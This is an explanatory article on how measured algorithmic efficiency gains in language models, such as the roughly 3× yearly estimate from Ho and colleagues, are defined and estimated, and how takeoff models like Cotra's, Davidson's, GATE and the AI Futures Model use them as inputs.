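# Measured algorithmic efficiency gains as inputs to AI takeoff models

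## Effective compute and how efficiency gains are expressed

In machine learning, algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Forecasters now use such estimates as inputs to takeoff models.

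A takeoff model is a set of equations that projects how fast AI will improve once AI systems do much of AI research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes the loop that such models simulate, in which better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better software, which makes better AI. "Software" here means anything that improves AI while the physical computing stays fixed, including algorithms, training methods and data. If the loop could keep accelerating with no new chips and no extra human researchers, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

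A takeoff model needs an estimate of how fast software improves today before it can project how much faster software would improve with far more researchers, and the result can depend heavily on that estimate. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges meant to span the published evidence, and an intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them. Learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together.

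### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for language models. For each token (a word or a piece of one), running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more per parameter. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ FLOP.

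DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The largest training runs have likely passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

What makes compute a useful yardstick is that performance tracks it so smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token, and found that it falls as a power law in training compute over many orders of magnitude. The exponent was small, about 0.05. At that rate ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, which is a poor return but a predictable one. A common general form is

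$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the rest declines. Subtract the floor, put both axes on a logarithmic scale, and the curve becomes nearly a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that this is a local empirical model and that different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Still, within its range, anyone can read the curve backwards, from a level of performance to the compute that buys it.

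Chinchilla is also an example of software improving while compute stays fixed. Its predecessor, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 smaller models to find the best way to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, and concluded that Gopher was too big and had been trained on too little text. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and this better allocation allowed it to beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

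### A curve moved to the left

Efficiency gains can be shown on a graph with training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. The line for an old training method rises to the right. A better method reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its line lies further left, and the horizontal gap between the lines is the efficiency gain. Anson Ho, one of the 2024 study's two lead authors, draws it this way in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

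If a new training method is four times as efficient as the old one, a developer can match the old performance with a quarter of the compute, or keep the old budget and get a model that would have taken four times as much compute under the old method. Effective compute measures the second option. It is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a chosen reference year or method. For example, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, with software four times as efficient as that of 2023, amounts to $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2023 terms. The number means little without the reference year.

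Two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown (2020), made an early estimate of growth in effective compute in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they estimated a 25-fold efficiency gain in image recognition over the same years. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They interpreted this figure as a comparison between the compute actually used for a 2018 model and the compute it would have taken to scale up 2012 models until they caught up, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Nobody ran that experiment, and Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

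Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used the same product to model takeoff. In its example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and a later one from Epoch AI convert research inputs into software efficiency, then multiply that by training compute.

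A narrower measure applies to a single improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to rise, using the old method, to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it as follows:

1. Train a model with compute $C$ and measure its performance without the improvement.
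2. Measure the performance at the same $C$ with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that the old method would need to reach the better score.
4. Divide: the gain is $C'/C$.

Davidson and colleagues use the example of Toolformer, a language model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on mathematics benchmarks although GPT-3 had used about 20 times the training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks is more than 20-fold. Toolformer is still not equal to GPT-3 in general, because a calculator helps with arithmetic, while extra training compute tends to help with nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues offer the measure only as a rough guide to an improvement's importance.

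### Units and conversions

Papers express the same rate of efficiency gain in several ways. If efficiency grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the gain is $\ln g$ log points per year or $\log_{10} g$ orders of magnitude per year, and the halving time is $12 \ln 2 / \ln g$ months. The halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed for fixed performance to fall by half, which is also how long efficiency takes to double.

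| Yearly factor | Halving time (months) | Log points per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12.0 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 2.83× | 8.0 | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| 3× | 7.6 | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| 10× | 3.6 | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| 60× | 2.0 | 4.09 | 1.78 |

The 2.83× row is an eight-month halving time written as a yearly factor, which many authors round to 3×. Log points are easy to misread as percentages. A gain of 1.10 log points is a tripling, or 200% growth.

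Halving times can also make large disagreements look modest. Halving times of eight months and two months correspond to annual efficiency gains of about 3× and 60×. Over five years, a 3× annual gain multiplies efficiency by 243, while a 60× annual gain multiplies it by nearly 780 million.

Log points are convenient because they add where factors multiply. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates the annual growth of effective compute from 1.5× for better hardware, 2.5× for rising investment and 3× for algorithms. The product is 11.25×, which the report rounds down to 10×. In log points the total is about 2.4, and software supplies 45% of it. Software's share would be about three quarters if the algorithmic rate were 60×, and a third if it were 2×. The choice of rate therefore also determines how much of AI's recent growth a modeller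 credits to software.

### The parallel-curve assumption

Expressing an efficiency gain as a single figure, such as "3× a year", assumes that the old and new curves are parallel, so that the horizontal gap between them is the same wherever it is measured.

In terms of the scaling law, a parallel shift means that the new method makes each FLOP count $k$ times, so the loss becomes $L_\infty + A(kC)^{-\alpha}$. The old method then needs exactly $k$ times as much compute at every level of loss. But an innovation could change the exponent instead, from $\alpha$ to some steeper $\alpha'$. With the floor unchanged, the gain then depends on $C$, the compute that the old method uses:

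$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

A scale-dependent innovation is a change whose efficiency gain grows with training compute. For example, if a new method raised the scaling exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 (made-up values), its gain would grow with the sixth root of compute. If it saved nothing at $10^{18}$ FLOP, it would save a factor of ten at $10^{24}$ FLOP. Researchers who tried it only on small models would probably discard it.

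*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute rather than a single multiplier, and its training experiments suggest that at least one major historical change steepened the curve. When the slope changes, the gain also depends on the direction of the comparison. It can be measured as how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one, or how much more the old method needs to match the new one. The two measures are equal if the lines are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the second is larger because it compares the methods at a higher level of performance.

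This is a serious complication for takeoff models. A software intelligence explosion by definition happens with physical compute held fixed, but the historical rates of efficiency gain come from years when compute grew several-fold annually. If part of the measured gain appeared only because training runs got bigger, that part would not carry over.

### What an estimate can be an estimate of

Training efficiency is performance per unit of compute spent on training a model, and inference efficiency is performance per unit of compute spent on running it. Hernandez and Brown focused on training efficiency because they cared more about which systems can be built than about how much compute those systems take to run. Tadepalli's model needs the rate at which inference efficiency improves, because a fixed stock of chips can run more automated researchers only if each one uses less compute.

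Training and inference efficiency can improve together. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so it also needs roughly a quarter as much compute per token to run. But training efficiency can also improve while inference efficiency falls. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before they answer, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models take substantially more compute to run.

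Those reasoning models come from post-training, the training that follows the main text-prediction stage. It includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of good responses to requests, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded post-training from their 2024 estimate. More recent studies include some of it, although developers publish little about how much compute it takes.

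Distillation is training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. It can make the smaller model look extraordinarily efficient, partly because analysts normally count only the smaller model's compute. Anson Ho's essay points out that distillation is also a problem for effective compute, because it reduces the compute needed to reach capabilities the larger model already has but doesn't let a developer exceed them with the same compute.

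Algorithmic progress can be divided into catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the contribution of better software to capabilities that no model has reached before. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher treats catch-up progress as directly measurable from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires guessing what older methods would have achieved with more compute than they were given. How closely the two rates track each other is disputed.

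Published central estimates run from about 2× to about 60× a year. Near the low end, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found a combined gain of 1.57× a year. At the high end, Scher measured catch-up among models released from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included, and got 16× or 60× a year depending on how he averaged across capability levels. Some of the gap is noise, since Scher's results for individual capability levels range from 2× to about 30,000×. But much of it comes from measuring different things, because Patel and Han varied only public pre-training methods in a controlled experiment, while Scher compared the models companies released, which reflect everything that went into them.

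Close agreement between estimates can be just as misleading. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three well-known estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. They don't independently confirm a single rate, because two concern training efficiency and the third concerns inference efficiency, where Byrnes attributes the gains mostly to distillation.

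## How takeoff models use a measured efficiency rate

The first major forecast to use a measured efficiency rate projected it forward as a fixed trend. In most later models, the rate is only a starting point, and software progress speeds up or slows down with the amount of research.

### Cotra's fixed halving time

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods. TAI is AI that has at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates on biological reference points, such as the computing power of a human brain or all the computation that nervous systems have performed over evolution. For neural networks that run on roughly as much computation as a brain, the median estimates alone ranged from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ FLOP, depending on how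 much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

These figures describe 2020 methods, so the forecast also needs a rate at which better methods reduce them. If efficiency doubles every $h$ years, the compute required in year $t$ is

$$C(t) = C_{2020} \times 2^{-(t-2020)/h}$$

TAI becomes affordable when this falling requirement meets the rising amount of compute a developer can pay for. $h$ is constant in the model, so neither hiring more researchers nor better AI shortens it.

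Cotra's main evidence for $h$ was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reprints her explanation for this choice. By 2019, the best open-source model needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a 2012 model, to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required had halved roughly every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown's 25-fold figure covers the period to 2018. Commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had improved slightly faster, and an older survey of six areas of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

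She then assumed a slower rate, arguing that benchmarks might overstate progress towards TAI. Large groups of researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but no transformative model exists yet, so the compute needed to train one has to fall as a side effect of other work. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Her halving times ranged from two years for the anchors that require the most compute to three and a half for those that require the least. These equal yearly efficiency gains of 1.41× and 1.22×, compared with the measured 1.68×. A summary by Epoch AI rounds her halving times to a doubling of efficiency every two to three years. She also capped the total gain at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

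Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic efficiency than on any other main component of her model and expected many readers to change her assumption, but this input turned out to matter most. Astral Codex Ten, citing John Crox's comparison with later Epoch data, puts her assumption at about 1.3× a year and the observed rate at 3.0×. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year, compared with the forecast 3.6×. On a log scale, algorithmic efficiency accounted for about 46% of the observed growth, compared with a fifth of the forecast growth.

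The discount for benchmarks explains less than a third of that error, or about 0.26 of the 0.84 log points between 1.3× and 3.0×. The other 0.58 was already in the image-recognition figure Cotra started with. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the savings on matching AlexNet, an easy task, while harder tasks still had a lot of room to improve. The 3.0× estimate also comes from tasks that researchers can measure, so it can't show whether Cotra was wrong to expect slower progress on a task nobody has measured.

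Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected separately that the model was overconfident because it treated the efficiency trend as a single number instead of a distribution.

### Letting research effort drive the rate

A fixed trend can't represent takeoff. If AI systems do more and more of the research, the rate of software progress ought to respond. Later modellers therefore borrowed an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity:

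$$g = \delta\, R^{\lambda} S^{-\beta}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of software efficiency in log points per year, $R$ is research effort and $S$ is the current level of software. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress. A positive $\beta$ means that improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

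That leaves $\delta$, which is simply whatever number makes the equation produce the right amount of growth. Nobody can observe it directly, so modellers work backwards from a measured rate:

$$\delta = g_0\, R_0^{-\lambda} S_0^{\beta}$$

where the zeros mark today's values. If today's research effort and software level both count as 1, then $\delta$ equals today's growth rate. An efficiency gain of 3× a year gives $\delta = 1.10$, and 10× a year gives 2.30.

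Here is an example with $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.32$, values that Epoch AI derived largely from the history of the chess program Stockfish.

1. Today $R = 1$ and $S = 1$. Software grows at 1.10 log points a year and doubles every 7.6 months.
2. AI systems then raise research effort tenfold. Since $10^{0.4}$ is about 2.5, growth rises to 2.76 log points, and software doubles in three months.
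3. Once software has doubled, further improvements are harder to find. Since $2^{-0.32}$ is about 0.80, growth would fall to 2.21 if research effort stayed the same.
4. But better software may also allow the same chips to do twice as much research. In that case growth rises to 2.92 log points, slightly faster than before the doubling.

In the last step, growth speeds up if the return to software research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Here $r$ is 1.25. As long as the exponents stay the same, the measured efficiency rate doesn't affect $r$, but it does determine how fast the loop runs. At 10× a year instead of 3×, every step in the loop takes 48% as long. Work whose duration doesn't depend on the loop, such as building chip factories, takes as long as before.

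Modellers often use the efficiency rate to estimate $r$ as well. If software and research effort both grow steadily, the equation implies that $r$ is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. An error in the efficiency rate can then distort estimates of both how fast the loop runs and whether it accelerates.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy added this kind of equation to Cotra's framework. His Full Takeoff Model simulates the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

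Davidson assumed that software efficiency was doubling every two and a half years, or growing 1.32× a year. He noted that most measurements in particular fields gave a doubling every one to two years, but followed Cotra in assuming slower progress for the algorithms that would train a fully general AI. He called this assumption conservative, and estimated that a faster rate would bring such AI two to five years closer.

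The model uses the 2.5-year figure both as a starting rate and to estimate the returns to research. Davidson combined it with what he called a shaky estimate of growth in research spending, and concluded that each doubling of cumulative spending had produced about 1.25 doublings of software. This implies cumulative spending had been growing by about 22% a year. If software had improved 3× a year with the same growth in spending, the estimate would be nearly five doublings instead of 1.25. Updating only the model's starting rate therefore leaves it with a return to research estimated from the old rate.

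Davidson expected investment to jump at a point he called "wake up", when companies and governments recognise how much advanced AI is worth. Cumulative software spending would then grow at about 25% a year, and software would double every 2.2 years from human effort alone. AI systems speed this up by taking over a growing share of research tasks, although a shortage of compute for experiments can slow progress.

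The software level then multiplies two quantities. One is the effective compute in the largest training run, which determines how many tasks AI can perform:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

In the model, doubling software efficiency lets developers train with twice as much effective compute and run twice as many AI workers on the same chips.

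Software doubles every 2.5 years in Davidson's simulation, but he used a faster rate to estimate how quickly superintelligence would follow once AI could do all cognitive work. For that estimate, he started from software that "is already doubling roughly once per year". He expected AI to increase the labour behind software research more than tenfold, and concluded that the next doubling would take a month or less. A tenfold speedup would shorten a one-year doubling to 1.2 months and a 2.5-year doubling to three months.

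### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts the same law of motion inside a model of the world economy. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, measures research effort as dollars spent on software research. It starts in 2025 with a software level of 1, research spending of $5 billion a year and software growth of 70% a year. With exponents of 0.14 on spending and 0.32 on the software level, the constant is

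$$\delta = 0.7 \times (5 \times 10^{9})^{-0.14} \approx 0.0307$$

It's much smaller than 0.7 only because the equation counts research effort in single dollars. (The paper's parameter table appears to swap the default for the spending exponent, 0.14, with the bottom of its range, 0.0625.)

Because 70% is a continuous growth rate, software doubles in almost exactly a year. The paper cites studies, including those by Hernandez and Brown and by Ho and colleagues, in which the compute needed for fixed performance halved every 9 to 16 months. A halving time of 12 months is near the middle of that range, so GATE has no discount like Cotra's. But when the paper considers how far software could eventually improve, it uses 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5×) a year for both language models and computer vision, which is faster than the simulation's starting rate of about 2× a year.

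In GATE, the starting rate falls quickly unless spending rises. After software efficiency doubles once, research spending has to be nearly five times as high to keep growth at 70%. This is partly because extra spending has a weak effect on growth in the model. Epoch AI starts with an exponent of 0.4 for research labour, then multiplies it by 0.35 because labour rises less than proportionally with spending.

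The model also sets a ceiling on software efficiency, and growth slows in proportion as the remaining distance to it, measured in logs, shrinks. The default ceiling is 10,000 times the 2025 level in the parameter table but 100,000 times in the accompanying text. The lower ceiling halves the growth rate by the time software is 100 times better, regardless of research spending. Epoch AI calls the ceiling highly speculative and lets users set it anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times the 2025 level.

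As in Davidson's model, a software improvement in GATE immediately makes all existing compute more effective, both for training and for running AI. Better hardware design improves only new chips.

| Model | Starting software rate | Main evidence | What software multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 1.22× to 1.41× a year | Image recognition, 2012–2019, slowed by judgement | Training compute |
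| Full Takeoff Model | 1.32× a year | Doublings every 1–2 years in specific fields, slowed by judgement | Training compute and the number of AIs |
| *GATE* | 2.01× a year | Halving times of 9–16 months | All compute, for training and running AI |

All three rates are below Ho and colleagues' figure of roughly 3× a year.

### How the rate changes software's share

If physical training compute grows 4.5× a year, close to the recent trend, and software efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 13.5× a year. In natural logs, compute contributes 1.50 and software 1.10, so software supplies 42% of the growth.

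| | Software at 3× a year | Software at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of effective compute | 13.5× | 45× |
| Software's share, in logs | 42% | 60% |
| Growth if compute stopped growing | 3× | 10× |
| Growth if software progress went twice as fast | 40.5× | 450× |

Software's share of AI progress also determines how much faster software research would speed up that progress. If AI doubled the speed of software progress while compute kept growing at its current rate, total growth in log points would rise by 42% in the first case and 60% in the second. The share is also the fraction of today's pace that would remain if the supply of chips stopped growing. If software improves 10× a year, chip shortages would therefore slow AI less, and automated research would speed it up more, than if software improves more slowly.

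### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the *Takeoff Forecast* in April 2025 as part of its AI 2027 scenario. The forecast starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. It predicts that this coder will arrive in March 2027 and assumes that training compute does not increase afterwards, so all further progress has to come from software.

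For each step between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long humans would take if they worked only on software. They then shortened that time using an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how much faster algorithms improve with AI's help than with human researchers alone. If humans would need five years for a step and the multiplier averaged ten, the step would take six months.

Today's efficiency rate affects how long each step should take human researchers alone. If a step requires a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency, they would need 6.3 years at 3× a year, but only three years at 10×. With the same multiplier, the takeoff would be less than half as long at the 10× rate.

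In December 2025 the same group replaced its forecast with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*. It belongs to the same family as the models of Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI, but it estimates how much effective compute advanced AI will need from a benchmark trend instead of from the human brain. The trend comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the coding tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human. The forecasters choose a task length that would correspond to fully automated coding, then extrapolate the trend to estimate the effective compute needed to reach it.

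An error in the efficiency rate affects the AI Futures Model differently from older models. In the older models, the target is a fixed amount of compute, so faster software progress always means reaching it sooner. In the AI Futures Model, a higher rate also raises the target. Suppose the task length doubles every six months. If effective compute has been growing 13.5× a year, each doubling seems to require 3.7 times as much of it. If it has been growing 45× a year, because software improves 10× a year instead of 3×, each doubling seems to require 6.7 times as much. Ten more doublings take five years in either case, provided the trends continue.

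The efficiency rate starts to matter when the ratio between compute growth and software growth changes. If compute stopped growing in this simplified example, and AI gave no extra help with research, the ten doublings would take nearly 12 years with software improving at 3× a year and just over eight at 10×. A takeoff also changes the ratio, because it speeds up software progress much more than chip production. As long as current trends hold, the efficiency rate therefore affects the model's projected date for automated coding less than its projections for what follows. AI Futures Project also reports that software accounts for most of the progress towards human-level AI in most of its simulations.

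Once coding is automated, the model depends heavily on what the forecasters call research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The fastest takeoffs happen when AI's research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The model also implicitly assumes that data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guesses that modelling data separately would make the timelines a bit longer.

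The new model's median date for full coding automation was three to five years later than the previous model's from the same group. Most of that change came from how the forecasters modelled AI's contribution to research before coding is fully automated, and less came from new evidence about AI progress.

### Where the measured rate and the model's rate differ

A takeoff model needs today's rate of progress across all software, but the usual estimates cover only part of it. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, yet Davidson's definition of software includes every kind of algorithmic improvement, and GATE has a single software level that covers everything. If pre-training efficiency improved 3× a year and post-training added another 2×, the true rate would be 6×, and $\delta$ would be 63% higher than the pre-training figure implies. Cotra's concern is that benchmarks may overstate the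 relevant rate, since the tasks that matter for takeoff may improve more slowly than the ones researchers can measure. Nobody knows the size of either correction, so there is no good reason to expect them to cancel out.

Ho and colleagues' estimate is also an average over 2012 to 2023, but the law of motion needs values of $g$, $R$ and $S$ from the same date. If growth had risen steadily from 0.7 to 1.4 log points a year over that period, the average would be 1.05, almost exactly what they found, but the value at the end would be 1.4, or about 4× a year instead of 2.9×. If growth had instead fallen from 1.4 to 0.7, the average would be the same, but the final value would be about 2× a year. A modeller who combines the long-run average with today's research spending assumes that growth stayed constant, which in this equation happens only if research effort rises just fast enough to offset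 the growing difficulty.

The biggest mismatch in modeling a software intelligence explosion may be using a training efficiency rate to count AI workers. In both Davidson's model and GATE, software that is three times as efficient lets the same chips do three times as much AI work. But training compute is proportional to parameters times data, while the compute needed to run a model depends, per token, on parameters alone. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. If developers follow that rule, a method that needs a third of the training compute for the same performance reduces the number of parameters by a factor of only $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, so the same chips can run only 1.7 times as many copies. After three years of threefold annual gains, training would be 27 times as efficient, but the same chips would run only about five times as many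 copies.

Developers don't always follow the rule. They can distil large models into small ones, or train small models on far more data than the rule recommends, and both methods produce AI that needs less compute to run than this calculation suggests. Reasoning models need more. The number of AI workers could therefore grow faster or slower than training efficiency, and a takeoff model that uses one rate for both can't represent either case. GATE lets its users trade training compute against running compute, but the software level multiplies both by the same factor. Epoch AI acknowledges that reducing algorithmic progress to a single dimension misses improvements whose value depends on the scale of computation.

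## Regressions on historical language models

The figure of roughly 3× a year comes from a regression on language model test scores. Ho and colleagues collected scores that other researchers had reported between 2012 and 2023, added 25 of their own evaluations of existing models, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score from its size, the amount of text in its training set and its publication date. The part of the prediction that depends on the date is their measure of algorithmic progress.

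### The scores

The score is perplexity, and lower is better. At each position in a test text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and perplexity is $e^{L}$. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

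Researchers have reported perplexity on the same few texts for many years, so a 2013 model can be compared with a 2023 one. Ho and colleagues used three of these benchmarks: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which contain Wikipedia articles and share a test set, and Penn Treebank, an older collection. They found about 410 models in 226 papers, and around 231 of the models had all the data required for the equation. Just under half of those were transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the rest were recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. For the main fit, Ho and colleagues kept at most three models from any one paper, since models from the same paper tend to resemble each other.

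The models' perplexity scores aren't perfectly comparable. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, and some changes that have little to do with algorithms have larger effects. In one experiment they cite, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's WikiText perplexity fell from 8.27 to 5.59, the equivalent of nearly four years of progress, when Wikipedia and other high-quality text were added to the training mix without changing the total amount of text. Ho and colleagues expect such differences in training data to affect only a few models, because about 85% of those in the dataset had trained on the benchmark's own training text. Refitting the equation to that 85% barely changed the result. They are less sure about context length, the amount of earlier text a model can use for each prediction. A rough calculation suggests that the yearly reduction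 in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from all algorithmic progress.

### The augmented scaling law

The equation starts from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, in which parameters and data have a term each:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

A model with too few parameters has a large first fraction and a model with too little text has a large second one. Ho and colleagues then let every parameter and every token count for more as the years pass:

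$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are the growth rates of parameter and data productivity in log points per year. If $g_D$ is 0.7, data productivity roughly doubles each year, so after two years one token has the same effect as about four tokens at the reference date.

A regression can't measure $g_D$ directly. It measures how much the loss falls from one year to the next at a given size, and how much it falls with extra data in a given year. Multiplying out the exponent in the data term separates these two slopes:

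$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}} t}, \qquad g_D = \frac{\beta_{\text{year}}}{\beta}$$

The parameter term works the same way. With the estimates in the first version of the study by Ho and colleagues, the calculation goes like this:

1. For data, $\beta_{\text{year}}$ is 0.036 and $\beta$ is 0.040, so $g_D$ is 0.90.
2. For parameters, the yearly slope is 0.004 and the exponent is 0.068, so $g_N$ is 0.06.
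3. Training compute is about $6ND$, so the two rates add up to 0.96 log points, or 2.6× a year.
4. The halving time is $12 \ln 2 / 0.96$, or 8.7 months.

The published median is 8.4 months. It differs slightly from the value calculated from the published coefficients because those coefficients are rounded and because the median comes from refitting the equation to 100 random resamples of the data.

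This result comes mostly from dividing one small number by another. If extra data lowers the loss only slightly, matching even a small yearly improvement takes a lot of data, so the measured rate is high. An error in $\beta$ therefore matters as much as an error in the time trend.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the equation, combining 15 structures with six strengths of a penalty that discourages overfitting. They compared the variants by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting the missing score. Their preferred variant explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out scores. In the first version of the study, its prediction error was a little under 25% lower than that of the best variant with no time trend. The date therefore helps to predict performance, but parameters and data account for most of the predictive accuracy.

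### One central estimate, several intervals

Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of about eight months in every version of their paper, but the 95% interval changed from 5 to 14 months in the first version to 2 to 22 months in the one they presented at the NeurIPS conference. The two intervals describe different things, so the wider one doesn't mean that the evidence became much weaker within a year. The difference is easier to see with all the 95% intervals side by side.

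| Version | What the estimate covers | Halving time in months (95% interval) | Yearly factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 2.7× (1.8×–6.3×) |
| First | Ten best variants pooled | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 2.9× (1.6×–256×) |
| Final | Preferred equation | 6.1 (2.4–14.8) | 3.9× (1.8×–32×) |
| Final | Different structures pooled | 7.5 (0.9–24.6) | 3.0× (1.4×–10,000×) |

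The interval of 5 to 14 months is rounded from the first row. It shows how much the estimate would vary across different samples of models if the preferred equation were right. The interval of 2 to 22 months comes from the last row, but at 90% confidence instead of 95% (1.7 to 22.5 months before rounding). It also includes uncertainty about which equation to use. The first version contained a similarly wide pooled interval, but not in its abstract.

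Ho and colleagues also made real changes. They rechecked the data and corrected errors, which shortened the preferred equation's halving time from 8.4 to 6.1 months. The first version pooled the ten variants that predicted best, while the final one pools equations with different structures, each with its best penalty, to better represent disagreement between them. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the study, separately found a bug in the code, but according to Epoch AI it didn't change the numbers much.

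Epoch AI's 2026 essay gives the range as 1.5× to 64× a year, which is the same 22 and 2 months converted into yearly factors. The upper end is very sensitive to rounding, because the unrounded figure of 1.7 months gives more than 130× a year. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of the fastest rates and report them only for transparency. The slow end is harder to dismiss, and at 1.5× a year software would improve more slowly than GATE assumes and only slightly faster than in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model.

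Many takeoff modellers quote the 3× figure without saying that it is the pooled estimate. The preferred equation in the final version gives nearly 4×.

The definition of training data makes an even bigger difference. The main fit counts each token in the training set once, however many times the model trained on it. Some of the older papers report 100 to 1,000 passes through the same text. If $D$ instead counts a token each time the model processes it, the median halving time in the final version falls from 6.1 months to 3.0, an efficiency gain of 16× a year. Assuming one pass where a paper doesn't report the number lowers the median to 1.7 months, with an interval that includes no progress. Ho and colleagues have a good reason to reject these definitions, since a model learns much less from its hundredth pass than from its first. Discounting repeated passes for this gives a median of 5.8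 months with the one-pass assumption and 3.4 months without it.

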